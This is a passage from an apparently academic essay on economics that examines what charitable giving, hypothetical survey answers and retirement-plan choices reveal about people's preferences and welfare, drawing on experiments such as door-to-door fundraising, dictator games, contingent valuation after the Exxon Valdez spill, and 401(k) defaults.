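That is evidence against pure altruism, but it doesn't show that donors enjoy giving. The g in the formula covers anything that attaches to the giver's own contribution. A woman who believes that her fair share is $10 will also keep giving $10 when others give more, and so will one who wants her name on the hospital's list of donors. (Some economists suspect that people who answer surveys about good causes are likewise buying moral satisfaction.)

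### A flyer on the doorknob

Another way to separate motives is to let people avoid the request. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, sent fundraisers to 7,668 households in wealthy towns around Chicago. Some collected for La Rabida, a well-liked local children's hospital, and others for an out-of-state hurricane research centre that few residents knew. One group of households had no warning, a second found a flyer on the doorknob the day before giving the hour of the visit, and a third got a flyer that also had a box to tick if they didn't want to be disturbed.

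Someone who likes giving to the hospital will probably try to be home when its fundraiser comes to the door, or send a cheque if she can't be. Someone who gives because she hates saying no will probably try to be out, and she has no reason to send a cheque.

Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer lowered this by about 4 percentage points, and the flyer with the box lowered it by about 10. About one in ten households given the box ticked it. The plain flyer hardly changed the share of households that gave, perhaps because it helped willing givers to be home as much as it helped reluctant givers to be out. The box reduced the share that gave by 28% for the hospital, from about 7%, and by 40% for the hurricane centre, from about 5%. Nearly all of the fall was in gifts of $10 or less. Only one household in the experiment gave by post or online.

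The evidence on opening the door is stronger than the evidence on giving. The fall in giving is statistically significant for the two charities together but not for the hospital alone. In the raw figures, hospital giving was slightly higher with the box, and the fall appears only after adjusting for the fundraiser, the date and the neighbourhood. The adjustment was needed because the researchers didn't run every version on every day.

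DellaVigna and colleagues then fitted a model in which a person loses some utility for every dollar her gift falls below $10, but only if she is facing the fundraiser. They chose $10 partly because gifts bunched there. To put a dollar value on avoiding the fundraiser, they offered other households different amounts to answer a survey and measured how much more often people came to the door. They estimated that refusing outright lowered a person's utility by as much as losing $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the hurricane centre.

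We can use the hospital estimates to see why Carla might have given $10. In the model, once she has given g dollars, another dollar is worth about a/(10.6 + g) to her, where a measures how much she cares about giving to this charity. At the door, each dollar up to the tenth also spares her discomfort worth about 37.5 cents. She keeps giving as long as these two benefits together are worth more than the dollar.

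| | Carla (a = 13) | Her neighbour (a = 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Gift with no social pressure | $2.40 | $7.40 |
| Gift to the fundraiser at the door | $10 | $10 |
| Effect of the visit on her utility | about −$1.40 | about +$2.00 |

Carla would rather have missed the visit and her neighbour is glad of it, but the fundraiser gives them the same receipt. The researchers estimated that only about half of all givers were glad of the visit, though about three-quarters of the hospital's donors would have given something without any pressure. When people who refused are included, the hospital's visits lowered welfare by $1.10 per household contacted and raised 24 cents per household after the fundraiser's wages.

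The results have other possible explanations. Households may have taken the flyer, and especially the box, as a sign of a low-quality charity, but then larger gifts should have fallen too. They may have wanted to look generous, which is close to social pressure, although ticking a box is a fairly visible way of refusing. Or they may have liked the charity but disliked talking to strangers. The researchers reply that such people would have given by post, and almost nobody did. This reply is weaker for small gifts, since someone happy to give $3 at the door may not bother to find an envelope and a stamp.

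Carla may also change her mind, which is a harder problem. Perhaps she likes giving when face to face with someone but dislikes the idea when she reads a flyer alone. The estimates then describe her view when she reads the flyer, and someone has to decide why that view of the visit should count for more than her view at the door.

The researchers did not design the experiment to separate pure altruism from warm glow or a wish for prestige. But they estimated that the value of giving falls steeply as the gift grows, which fits warm glow better than concern for what the hospital can do with the money.

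### Choosing not to know

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2006), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether people who behave fairly care about the other person's outcome. Their participants played a version of the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money each of two people gets. In the open version, the decider could take $6 and leave the other person $1, or take $5 and leave $5. About three-quarters chose the even split.

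In the hidden version, the decider still got $6 from option A and $5 from option B, but didn't know what the other person would get. Either the payoffs were as before, or the other person's two amounts were swapped, so that A was better for both of them. The decider could find out for free by clicking a button.

Anyone who would give up a dollar to raise the other person's payment from $1 to $5 should click to see the payoffs. If the payoffs conflict, she can choose B, and if they don't, she can take the $6 without lowering the other person's payment. Yet *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44% of the participants chose without looking. Dana and colleagues also found significantly less generous behaviour than in the open version. They concluded that many people had been fair in the open version mainly because they disliked appearing unfair, to themselves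 or to others.

In a comment on the original experiment, Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the finding under double-blind conditions, which are meant to stop experimenters from linking choices to people. Their result makes it less likely that participants were only trying to impress the experimenter, and more likely that some were protecting their opinion of themselves. Grossman and Hua pooled 14 published studies and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) stayed ignorant. The rate in individual studies ran from 16% to 73%, which is a wide range to attribute to a single motive.

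This is partly because people leave the button unclicked for different reasons. Some don't pay attention. In the original design, a participant who did nothing stayed ignorant. When Grossman made participants actively choose whether to look, far fewer stayed ignorant, and fewer still did when the payoffs appeared unless they opted out. Laziness can't be the whole explanation, because people readily click when ignorance gives them no excuse for being selfish. A few avoid the information to be generous, committing to the kind option before they can find out what it costs. Dana and colleagues designed the experiment to uncover the motive for one choice, but it depends on a second choice whose motive is also uncertain.

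### When taking is allowed

In a 2007 experiment, John List changed the dictator game by letting some dictators take money from the other player. In his basic version, both players had $5, and the dictator had another $5 to keep or share. About seven in ten dictators gave something. When other dictators could also take $1 from the other player, only about a third gave. When they could take up to $5, about one in ten gave anything, and most took money.

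If dictators give because they want the other player to have more money, a chance to take shouldn't stop them giving unless they would rather take, as some presumably would. But someone who gives $1 when she can't take, and neither gives nor takes when she can, has reversed her choice between giving and keeping, although both were available each time. As with Sen's guest and the apples, the other options change what her choice means, since keeping everything is the meanest thing she can do when she can't take, but a sort of restraint when she can.

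Participants look for clues about what an experimenter expects, and a menu that includes taking may suggest that taking is acceptable. The game without taking also gives a clue, because the only unusual thing a dictator can do with the money is give some away. The change in giving between the two games shows that giving depends on the other options available. Because neither menu is neutral, the change doesn't show that the original generosity was fake, or how much people care about the other player when nothing influences them.

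### From groups to a single giver

Changing the situation can identify a motive that a single choice can't, if the possible motives predict different responses to the change. Usually it identifies how common each motive is in a group. DellaVigna and colleagues compared households that got different flyers, so they never saw how the same household would have behaved under each. Their estimates imply that a donor to the hospital had roughly an even chance of being glad of the visit, but we still wouldn't know whether Carla was glad.

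Their results also cover only giving at the door. A household that refuses there may send large cheques elsewhere, and the researchers warn that altruism or a desire for status may matter more for those gifts. Pressure may also change over time. When the researchers returned in the autumn of 2008, during the financial crisis, fewer people gave and the box made less difference. They suggest that people found it easier to refuse when they could say "sorry, times are tough", though there were too few visits in those weeks to be sure.

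To learn about Carla herself, a researcher would have to put her in several situations, varying whether she got a warning and whether other people's gifts were large or small. But by the third visit she would probably have guessed that someone was studying her generosity, which would give her a new reason to give.

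## How far answers to hypothetical choices can be trusted

A researcher who can't keep sending fundraisers to Carla's door could ask her what she would give. Asking is almost the only way to learn how much people value some things. Many Americans who will never visit Prince William Sound in Alaska would still be sorry to see it covered in oil. They don't buy tickets to it or move house to be near it, so their concern doesn't show up in any price. Economists call the value they place on it passive use value, or existence value.

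Behaviour gives some evidence of how much people value the places they use. Economists can treat what anglers spend on getting to a lake as the price of a visit, and can use house prices to estimate what buyers pay for cleaner air. Neither method captures the value to people who care about a place but never use it. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil into Prince William Sound. A team of economists that included McFadden estimated the loss from missed recreation at about $4 million. Another team surveyed the American public and estimated that people would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson 2012) reports both figures, and Carson led the survey. The $3 billion was only about $30 per American household, and nearly all of it came from people who had not lost a fishing trip.

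Carson defends surveys on the grounds that the right value for such concerns probably lies somewhere between zero and infinity. A government treats the value as zero if it leaves the concerns out of its calculations, and as infinite if it bans an activity to protect them whatever the cost.

### How a survey produces a dollar figure

In a contingent valuation survey, people say whether they would pay for a public programme that the researcher describes. A careful one has four steps:

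1. The interviewer explains the problem and the government's plan for dealing with it, in words that someone who didn't finish high school can follow.
2. The interviewer explains how everyone would have to pay if the plan went ahead, usually through a tax or a utility bill.
3. Each respondent votes for or against the plan at a single cost, which the researcher varies at random from one respondent to the next.
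4. Follow-up questions check whether the respondent believed the description.

The Exxon Valdez questionnaire ran to 39 pages, plus maps, photographs and cards. A question of this kind might read: "If escort ships for oil tankers cost your household a one-time tax of $30, would you vote for or against them?" Suppose the answers came out like this:

| One-time tax | Share voting for the plan |
|---|---|
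| $10 | 80% |
| $30 | 60% |
| $60 | 40% |
| $120 | 20% |

Since 80% would pay $10 and only 60% would pay $30, about 20% of households value the plan between those amounts. A cautious analyst counts these households at $10, and likewise uses the lowest value in the range for each of the other groups. The average is then 0.2 × $10 + 0.2 × $30 + 0.2 × $60 + 0.2 × $120, or $44. For a million households, the plan is worth at least $44 million.

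The $44 average depends heavily on how much the respondents willing to pay the most would really pay. If the fifth who accepted $120 would have paid $300 on average, the average for all households would rise to $80. We can't tell from the answers whether they would have, because the researcher asked nobody about more than $120.

The researcher could instead ask for the largest amount each person would pay. Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, did this in Warsaw, asking how much extra tax people would pay each year for five years to put solar panels in stations and parks. An amount contains more information than a yes or a no, but people also have more reason to misstate it. Someone who wants the panels may overstate her amount if she thinks the city will add up the answers to decide whether to build them, or understate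 it if she thinks her answer will set her own bill.

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between options that differ in more than one way. For example, one plan might protect 20 km of coast for $20, another might protect 30 km for $50, and a third option might be to do nothing. Each person makes several such choices, and the economist fits the logit rule to them. Suppose the fitted utility rises by 0.4 for every extra 10 km and falls by 0.02 for every extra dollar. Protecting another 10 km is then worth 0.4/0.02, or $20. Both numbers are measured relative to the size of the random term in the logit rule, so dividing one by the other cancels that scale.

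### Do people pay what they say they would?

People who tell an interviewer they would pay a tax don't then have to pay it, so what they say can differ from what they would actually pay. Economists call this gap hypothetical bias. They usually measure it by offering a good to one group for real money and making the same offer hypothetically to another.

In 2001, John List and Craig Gallet pooled experiments of this kind and concluded that people overstated their values by a factor of about three. Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, re-examined the evidence using only the 28 studies that asked about real and hypothetical payments in the same way, which gave 83 comparisons. The average ratio of stated to actual payment was 2.6, but the median was only 1.35, because a few extreme results, one as high as 25, pulled the average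 up. The gap also grew with the amount. When people said they would pay $10, they paid about that much, but when they said $32.50, they paid about half.

*Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) pooled 131 studies. People in those studies said they would spend about twice what they actually spent, according to *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018). Hu warned that even this estimate of the gap may be too low, because the "real" spending also took place in experiments, where some people knew that researchers were watching.

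The results vary too much to support a single correction, such as dividing every survey answer by two. Researchers have instead tried to prevent the bias. In "cheap talk", they tell people that respondents often exaggerate and ask them not to. Crane reports that cheap talk closed 41% of the gap in Penn and Hu's data, while asking people how certain they were of their answers closed 99% and stressing that the answers mattered closed 95%.

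The 99% is less impressive than it looks because researchers who ask about certainty usually count an unsure yes as a no, and they have to decide how sure is sure enough. They can set that threshold by comparing answers with real payments, but they have no such payments for a distant wilderness. Cheap talk is hard to assess because readers often can't see the script. In *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice experiments*, Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga (2025) reviewed 172 articles on cheap talk and found that only a minority made the script available.

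Sometimes the bias doesn't appear. In *Does the willingness to pay for sustainable investments differ...?*, Engler, Gutsche and Ziegler (2025) studied more than 2,100 investors in Germany and France. Willingness to pay for sustainable investments was not significantly higher among those who made hypothetical choices than among those who chose with real incentives.

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, warns against reading too much into findings like this when an experimenter wants to know the effect of changing something. Suppose shoppers would really pay $3 for a plain carton of eggs and $4 for one labelled cage-free, but in a survey they say $3 and $6. A researcher who checks only the plain carton will find no bias, and may then trust a survey that triples the value of the label. If shoppers instead add $2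 to every answer, both prices are wrong but the difference between them is right. Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments and found that the bias in the average answer was often a poor guide to the bias in the effect, and sometimes had the opposite sign.

Health researchers have found that choice experiments err mostly by predicting that people will take up treatments or services they later decline. Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, combined ten studies that compared predictions from choice experiments with what people later did. The predictions were correct for 89% of the people who took up a treatment or service, but only 52% of those who didn't. If 100 out of 200 patients took up a vaccine, an experiment with those error rates would predict 137.

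### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Exaggeration would matter less if people still offered more money for larger benefits. In an often-cited study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups of shopping mall visitors what they would pay for a plan to stop birds dying in oil. One group heard that the plan would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and the third 200,000. All three offered about the same amount. It is hard to treat these answers as measures of how much people value the birds when saving a hundred times as many made so little difference.

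Carson replies that the researchers had also told people what share of the bird population was at stake: "much less than 1%" in the first version, "less than 1%" in the second and "about 2%" in the third. An ecologist might also have seen little difference between them. When Michael Hanemann repeated the study in a similar setting with 1% and 10% of the population, people offered significantly more for the larger share. This reply works if people care about the survival of the species, but someone who cares about the death of each bird should still have offered more to save another 198,000 birds.

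Carson had earlier reviewed the literature and found 30 tests in which people offered more money for more of a good. Two came from large surveys with personal interviews, one about DDT on the seabed off Los Angeles and the other about mining near Kakadu National Park in Australia. In both, people offered almost twice as much for the larger programme. Surveys can therefore avoid the problem in the bird study, which economists call insensitivity to scope. But a survey passes these tests if people reliably offer more for the larger programme, even if the amount they offer is far too small or too large.

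In a 1994 article in *Contingent Valuation*, Diamond and Jerry Hausman (the economist, not the philosopher Daniel Hausman) called for a stricter test. Suppose a household would pay $50 to protect two lakes, and $40 to protect the first alone. Once it has paid $40 to protect the first, it should be willing to pay another $10 for the second. Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed such an adding-up test. They thought the failures were part of a wider "embedding effect", in which people offer similar sums for things that should differ in value, such as one lake and a whole region of lakes.

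Carson objects that the test requires people to imagine they have already bought the first lake, which is hard to do. He also points to an experiment in which students failed the test with coffee and pizza. This defends surveys by suggesting that purchases have the same problem. If people's values for a slice of pizza don't add up either, part of the problem is the assumption that everyone has a settled ranking for researchers to find.

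Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch offered a different explanation in 1992. They asked one group of people how much they would pay towards various public causes, and another group how much moral satisfaction they would get from contributing. The two groups ranked the causes in largely the same order. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were stating what they would pay for the satisfaction of contributing to a good cause, like Andreoni's warm-glow givers. That would explain the answers about birds, since helping 200,000 birds may not feel much better than helping 2,000.

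The ratings don't prove this, however. People may find it more satisfying to support a cause because they think it does more good. The two rankings would then agree even if everyone in the first group had been pricing the cause itself. A better test would change how much good a payment does while keeping the act of contributing the same, which is roughly what the scope tests do. Their mixed results suggest that moral satisfaction accounts for some answers and not others. (Whether an economist should count concern for others as a benefit is a separate question.)

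### Paying to keep something and being paid to lose it

Survey researchers usually ask people what they would pay to protect something. When people are asked instead how much money would make up for losing it, they often give much higher figures. Critics have taken this gap as a sign that survey answers are unreliable.

Standard theory does predict a gap in some cases, though, between what people would pay to keep something and what they would accept for losing it. If you break a mug and the shop sells the same one for $8, you wouldn't have paid more than $8 to save it, and $8 will make up for its loss. You can't buy a replacement for a stretch of wild coast. You couldn't pay more than you have to save it, but there may be no sum that would make up for losing it. Hanemann showed in 1991 that the two amounts can therefore differ greatly for a public good with few close substitutes. Psychologists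 add that people tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size.

The gap also appears outside surveys. Carson cites a meta-analysis by John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell, who found gaps of similar size whether people were answering hypothetical questions or trading real goods. The gap is therefore weak evidence that surveys fail where markets succeed.

Data alone can't settle whether economists should measure the compensation people would need for a loss or what they would pay to prevent it. If the public has a right to a clean coast, an oil company should pay whatever would make up for the loss. Otherwise, the relevant measure is what people would pay for protection. In theory, compensation is the right measure for an oil spill. The Exxon Valdez survey instead asked what people would pay, so its $3 billion estimate was probably too low in this respect.

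### When an answer might change the outcome

Economists who defend surveys say that most of these experiments test the wrong thing. A researcher who tells students that their answers are "purely hypothetical" has given them no reason to answer carefully. Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, ask when it would be in a person's own interest to answer truthfully. For a yes-or-no question about a public programme, the conditions are roughly these:

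- She thinks there is some chance that her answer will affect the decision, and that a yes makes the programme more likely.
- If the programme goes ahead, she will have to pay, whatever she answered.
- Her answer won't affect any other offer, such as a cheaper version next year.

Suppose escort ships are worth $50 to Ruth and would cost her $30. If answering yes raises the chance of getting them by one in a million, her expected gain is $20 divided by a million. If the ships are worth only $20 to her, answering yes brings an expected loss of $10 divided by a million, so she should say no. The honest answer is better for her in both cases, and a larger chance would raise the stakes without changing that. If her answer can't affect the decision, every answer leaves her equally well off, so economic theory doesn't predict which one she will give. Economists call a survey consequential when people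 think their answers might matter.

The argument explains why Ruth wouldn't lie better than it explains why she would make an effort to answer accurately. Two-thousandths of a cent is little reason to concentrate through a 39-page questionnaire. But voters also have little incentive to choose carefully, and many still try to vote well.

The theory also predicts when people will mislead. If a charity asks whether Carla would give to a new appeal, she can say yes to get the appeal started and leave other people to pay for it. If a supermarket is deciding whether to stock cage-free eggs, a shopper who might want them one day has a reason to say she would buy them. Many of the comparisons that found a large hypothetical bias involved such voluntary gifts or goods for sale.

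Carson, Groves and colleagues (2004), in *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits*, tested the theory at a sports card show in Tucson, Arizona. They asked groups of visitors to vote on buying ticket stubs from the baseball game at which Cal Ripken Jr. broke the world record for consecutive games played. If the majority voted yes, everyone in the group had to buy a stub at a fixed price, and otherwise nobody got one. This made the stub a public good. The researchers varied the chance that the vote would count, and expected the same share of yes votes at every chance above zero, but not necessarily at zero. In some groups, voting yes also raised a person's chance of getting the stub another way, and there the researchers expected too many yes votes. The results fitted the theory, and Carson, Groves and List (2014), in *Consequentiality*, drew the same conclusion from a field experiment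 on voting.

Comparisons outside the laboratory are also fairly favourable to surveys. Carson and colleagues collected 83 studies that had valued the same thing by survey and by behaviour, such as travel to a fishing site. On average, the survey figure was 11% lower than the behavioural one. Surveys that closely copied the wording of a real ballot measure have produced results close to the vote. The ballot comparison is more reassuring, because the travel figures are estimates with errors of their own and don't cover places that people value without using. Carson notes that in published comparisons the two figures tend to be either nearly equal or very far apart. He takes this as a sign that researchers publish what they expected to find.

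Zawojska and Krawczyk point out that scripts meant to convince people that a survey matters often fail, and that researchers can't observe what people believe. People who like a policy may also be more likely to think that the survey will influence it, so differences between the answers of believers and doubters may partly reflect how much they like the policy. And people who think their answers count may worry about imposing a tax on everyone else, and so not report what the policy is worth to them personally.

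Their Warsaw study tried a method that doesn't need this belief. After the question about solar panels, respondents said what they would pay for another good that was really for sale. The researchers told them that they might replace a person's offer for this good with the offer of someone who had given a similar answer about the panels. Anyone who misstated their view of the panels therefore risked ending up with an offer that didn't suit them. The method works only if people who agree about the panels also tend to agree about the good on sale. People who answered under this scheme offered significantly more for the panels than people asked without it. If the scheme did make people more truthful, the ordinary answers were too low, which is the opposite of the usual bias.

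### From the Exxon Valdez to Deepwater Horizon

Much of this research began with a dispute over money. The state of Alaska paid for the Exxon Valdez survey, and Exxon received the results and settled for about $3 billion. About $2 billion of that was for cleanup and restoration, so the settlement matches the survey figure less closely than it seems to. The Coast Guard later adopted a version of the spill-prevention plan described in the questionnaire, so it was reasonable for respondents to think their answers might matter.

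After the settlement, Exxon held a conference to present research it had sponsored for the case. The overall conclusion was that contingent valuation was unreliable. The US government responded by appointing a panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. In 1993, the panel reported to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) that well-conducted surveys could be "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process". For surveys meant for court, it recommended in-person interviews and a test of whether separate groups offered more money for a larger benefit.

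Nearly twenty years later, Jerry Hausman (2012) wrote in *Contingent Valuation* that his opinion of such surveys had gone from "dubious" to "hopeless". His main complaint was about embedding and scope, but he also objected to hypothetical bias and to the gap between what people say they would pay for something and what they say they would accept to give it up. He believed that people were often "inventing their answers on the fly". In that case a better questionnaire wouldn't help, because there would be no preference for it to measure. He wanted the surveys to have no weight in public decisions. For environmental damage, he suggested that trustees could work out the cost of restoring the habitat and elected politicians could decide the rest.

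In the same issue of the journal, Carson answered that ignoring surveys means valuing things the public cares about at zero, which is almost never right. He also pointed out that restoration costs have no direct connection with what people lose. Taken to an extreme, the habitat method would let someone destroy all the wetlands in San Francisco Bay and make up for it with prairie in Nebraska. In *From Hopeless to Curious*, Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) disputed Hausman's reading of the evidence but said only that the debate was still open.

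Hausman's remark about invented answers is surely true of some surveys. It seems less true of others, in which people offer more for larger programmes and vote much as they said they would. But Carson's point about zero doesn't show that any particular survey figure is more accurate than zero. If people would really pay $5 and the survey estimate is $50, zero is closer to the true value.

Economists on both sides had money or reputation at stake. Exxon paid for much of the critical research, and Carson has spent decades doing these surveys for governments. He also helped value the damage from the 2010 oil spill at BP's Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Richard Bishop and colleagues published the result in *Science* in 2017, after BP had settled with the government. They estimated that the average household would pay about $153 to prevent a similar spill, or $17.2 billion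 for the whole country. Households that read about a longer list of injuries to wildlife and coast offered more than households that read a shorter one, as the NOAA panel would have wanted.

### Swiss votes on citizenship

Nobody can check the $17.2 billion against what Americans would really have paid. In Switzerland, however, researchers had a rare chance to compare hypothetical answers with real decisions in detail. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on immigrants' applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet with details about each applicant, such as age, sex, country of origin, education and language skills, and then voted in secret. Researchers therefore knew what voters had been told about each applicant, whereas economists seldom know what information shoppers have when they choose.

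In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) asked 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities to accept or reject invented applicants. They compared how much each feature of an applicant changed the chance of rejection in the survey and in the referendums. In the real votes, the rejection rate for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia was 15 to 19 percentage points higher than for otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. People might well hide that kind of discrimination from a researcher.

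In the best version of the survey, they didn't. The researchers tried several layouts:

| How people saw the applicants | Average error, in percentage points | Largest error | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at a time, in a table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two at a time, in paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| One at a time, in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| One at a time, in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 72% |

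The single paragraph looked most like the real leaflets, yet it missed nearly all of the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants. Hainmueller and colleagues think people paid more attention when they had two applicants to compare. Someone who clicks "accept" every time shows no reaction to an applicant's origin, even if it would affect her vote. The results also depended on who answered. This penalty disappeared when the researchers ran a version of the survey with students and staff at a university in Zurich.

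Even the best layout implied that voters would reject only 21% of the real applicants, when they had rejected 37%. The survey gave a good measure of how much each feature mattered, but it underestimated how strict voters would be overall. This is Fitzgerald's distinction between effects and averages. A town could have relied on the survey to learn whether origin influenced its voters, but a court setting damages for an oil spill needs the overall amount, which is the kind of figure the Swiss answers got wrong.

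## When people choose against their own interests or considered wishes

In Switzerland, researchers used real votes as the standard for judging survey answers. But a real decision can be a poor guide to what is good for the person who made it, or to what she would want after thinking it over.

Retirement saving in the United States is the standard example. Many employers offer a plan called a 401(k), in which workers invest part of their pay and the employer often adds money of its own. Laibson (2010), in *Revealed Preferences, Normative Preferences and Behavioral Welfare Economics*, gives these participation rates for workers who have been at a typical firm for a year:

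| How workers join | Share in the plan |
|---|---|
| They stay out unless they sign up | 40% |
| They stay out unless they tick a box on a simple form | 50% |
| They have to say whether they want to join | 70% |
| They are in unless they opt out | 90% |

Workers are free to join or stay out under all four systems. Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that most workers don't want the plan, while someone who saw only the last row would conclude that nearly all do.

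Suppose the four rows described the same 100 workers, and that anyone who would take the trouble to sign up would also stay in if the firm enrolled her. Then 40 workers join under every system and 10 stay out under every system. Whether the other 50 join depends on the system, so the puzzle about what workers want concerns them. When they have to decide, 30 join and 20 don't.

In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) define normative preferences as those that represent a person's actual interests, which makes them mostly a matter of welfare. But they also write of "true" preferences, which suggests what the person would want if they weren't making a mistake. That can differ from what is in the person's interests. For example, a worker might knowingly accept a poorer retirement so that she can support her parents now. Laibson, a co-author of the paper, calls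 normative preferences "philosophical constructs" and says that evidence alone can't settle debates about them.

### Five warning signs

Beshears and colleagues describe five circumstances, including passive choice, in which people's choices are more likely to depart from their interests. A worker who never fills in the form to join a retirement savings plan may be putting off the decision, or may take the default as her employer's advice. At four companies that switched to automatic enrolment, participation six months after hiring was between 25% and 43% before the change and between 86% and 96% after it.

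Complexity is another reason people choose against their own interests. Hard choices make people delay and avoid options they don't understand. At the end of 2005, Americans could choose among 8,454 mutual funds. Across retirement plans, participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten additional funds offered. When two firms let workers join at a preset contribution rate with a preset mix of investments, participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points, although workers could still choose any of the old options.

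People also choose badly when they have little personal experience to learn from. Someone who pays a late fee on a credit card soon learns to pay on time, but she can't retire several times to find out how much she should have saved. People also seem to learn little from others' losses. When Enron and two other companies went bankrupt, their employees lost retirement savings that they had invested heavily in company shares, but workers elsewhere did little to reduce their holdings in their own employers.

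Marketing by third parties can also lead people to choose against their own interests. Funds that track the same index of 500 large American companies have charged fees that differ by a factor of about ten, and better customer service doesn't explain the gap. An investor's choice of an expensive fund isn't evidence that they prefer higher fees. With other products, it is harder to tell whether a choice is a mistake. Someone who prefers Pepsi in a blind taste test but enjoys drinking Coke from a Coke bottle may not be making a mistake by choosing Coke.

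The last warning sign is a choice between now and later. Suppose that filling in the enrolment form takes Nina 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 units soon afterwards. She gives anything in the future half the weight of the same thing today, which economists call present bias. On Monday she considers filling in the form on Friday. Both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so the plan is worth −½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 1, and she decides to do it. On Friday the effort is immediate. Filling in the form is now worth −4 + ½ × 6 = −1, so she puts it off until next week, when the same thing happens. Nina's plans and her actions therefore reveal opposite preferences about enrolling.

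A warning sign doesn't prove that someone has made a mistake. A worker with expensive debts, for example, may be right to stay out of the plan. A warning sign also doesn't show which choice is mistaken. Staying in a plan by default is as passive as staying out by default, so there is as much reason to distrust the 90% as the 40%.

### Six ways of estimating interests

Beshears and colleagues suggest six ways to estimate normative preferences when choices are doubtful, and they say that none of the six is ideal.

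1. **Structural estimation.** An economist fits a model of behaviour that includes people's errors, then leaves the errors out when working out what is good for them. For Nina, this would mean giving the future full weight, so that enrolling is worth 6 − 4 = 2. But someone has to decide that her half weight is an error, and the model may be wrong.
2. **Active decisions.** The employer makes everyone choose. At one firm that gave new employees 30 days to decide, about 95% did so, some of them after repeated reminders. This removes the pull of the default, but it doesn't help a worker who has no idea what to choose.
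3. **Asymptotic choice.** The economist gives more weight to what people choose once they have experience. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, which suggests that most of them aren't choosing to pay for the convenience of being late.
4. **Aggregated choices.** If people's errors cancel out, the average choice shows what suits a typical person. It doesn't show what suits everyone, and it is misleading when most people err in the same direction. In surveys, for example, workers on average rate their employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund.
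5. **Self-reports.** The economist asks people what they think they should do. At one company, two-thirds of those surveyed said they were saving too little. A third of these planned to save more within two months, and almost none did.
6. **Informed preferences.** The economist gives more weight to people with real expertise and no conflict of interest. A little education isn't enough. A two-page survey explaining how to benefit from the employer's contributions didn't lead workers outside the plan to join it, even though some were passing up free money.

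Several of these methods suggest that the 40% rate is too low. Many workers say they should save more, and more join when they have to decide. Laibson also reports that workers who had to decide chose savings rates they would otherwise have taken three years to reach, so many who were slow to enrol were probably delaying rather than refusing. Of the four figures, the 70% is the best evidence of what workers would choose without a default. It is weaker evidence of what is good for them, because a deadline makes people decide without making them well informed. In the model Laibson presents, forcing a decision works best when workers are well informed, tend to procrastinate and differ in how much they ought to save. Otherwise, a well-chosen default works better.

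Beshears and colleagues would let a government or employer steer people with a default only when most of the measures of people's preferences agree and people can easily opt out. When the measures conflict, they think the government should leave people alone.

### Bernheim and Rangel's rule

All of this requires an economist to judge which choices are mistakes. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to avoid most of these judgments. Under their rule, x is better than y for a person only if, in all the choice situations that count, she never chooses y when x is available.

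Bernheim and Rangel describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options, and d is an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may change what a person chooses but that a planner treats as irrelevant to how good the options are. Examples include defaults, the order of a list and the time of the decision. To tell ancillary conditions from features of the options, they suggest imagining that a planner chooses for her. If the planner has to give her a red car or a green one, she will still have to drive it, so the colour is a feature of the options. The time at which she would have decided no longer applies when the planner decides instead, so it is an ancillary condition.

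A well-known experiment from 1990 shows how the rule can leave two options unranked. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug first and asked whether they would sell it back for the same sums. Every student would leave with either the mug or the money, but the median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Suppose that Leo would have behaved like the median student in either group:

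| Sum offered | If Leo is choosing | If Leo is selling | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Takes the mug | Keeps the mug | The mug is better |
| $5 | Takes the money | Keeps the mug | Neither is better |
| $8 | Takes the money | Sells the mug | The money is better |

An economist can therefore say that the mug is worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to Leo. That is enough to know that he should get the mug if it costs $2, but not enough to know whether he should get it if it costs $5.

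The rule has some attractive properties. If someone chooses an option in a situation that counts, the rule never ranks another available option above it. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that its rankings can't form a circle, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. But of the 100 workers, it ranks joining above staying out for 40, ranks staying out above joining for 10, and gives no ranking for the other 50. Those 50 are the only workers whose behaviour depends on how the firm runs enrolment. If defaults and forms are ancillary conditions, the rule will never give a ranking for the people affected by a change in them, because those people choose differently under the two systems. This makes the rule least useful for judging changes to defaults and forms, which are the policies economists most often want to judge with it.

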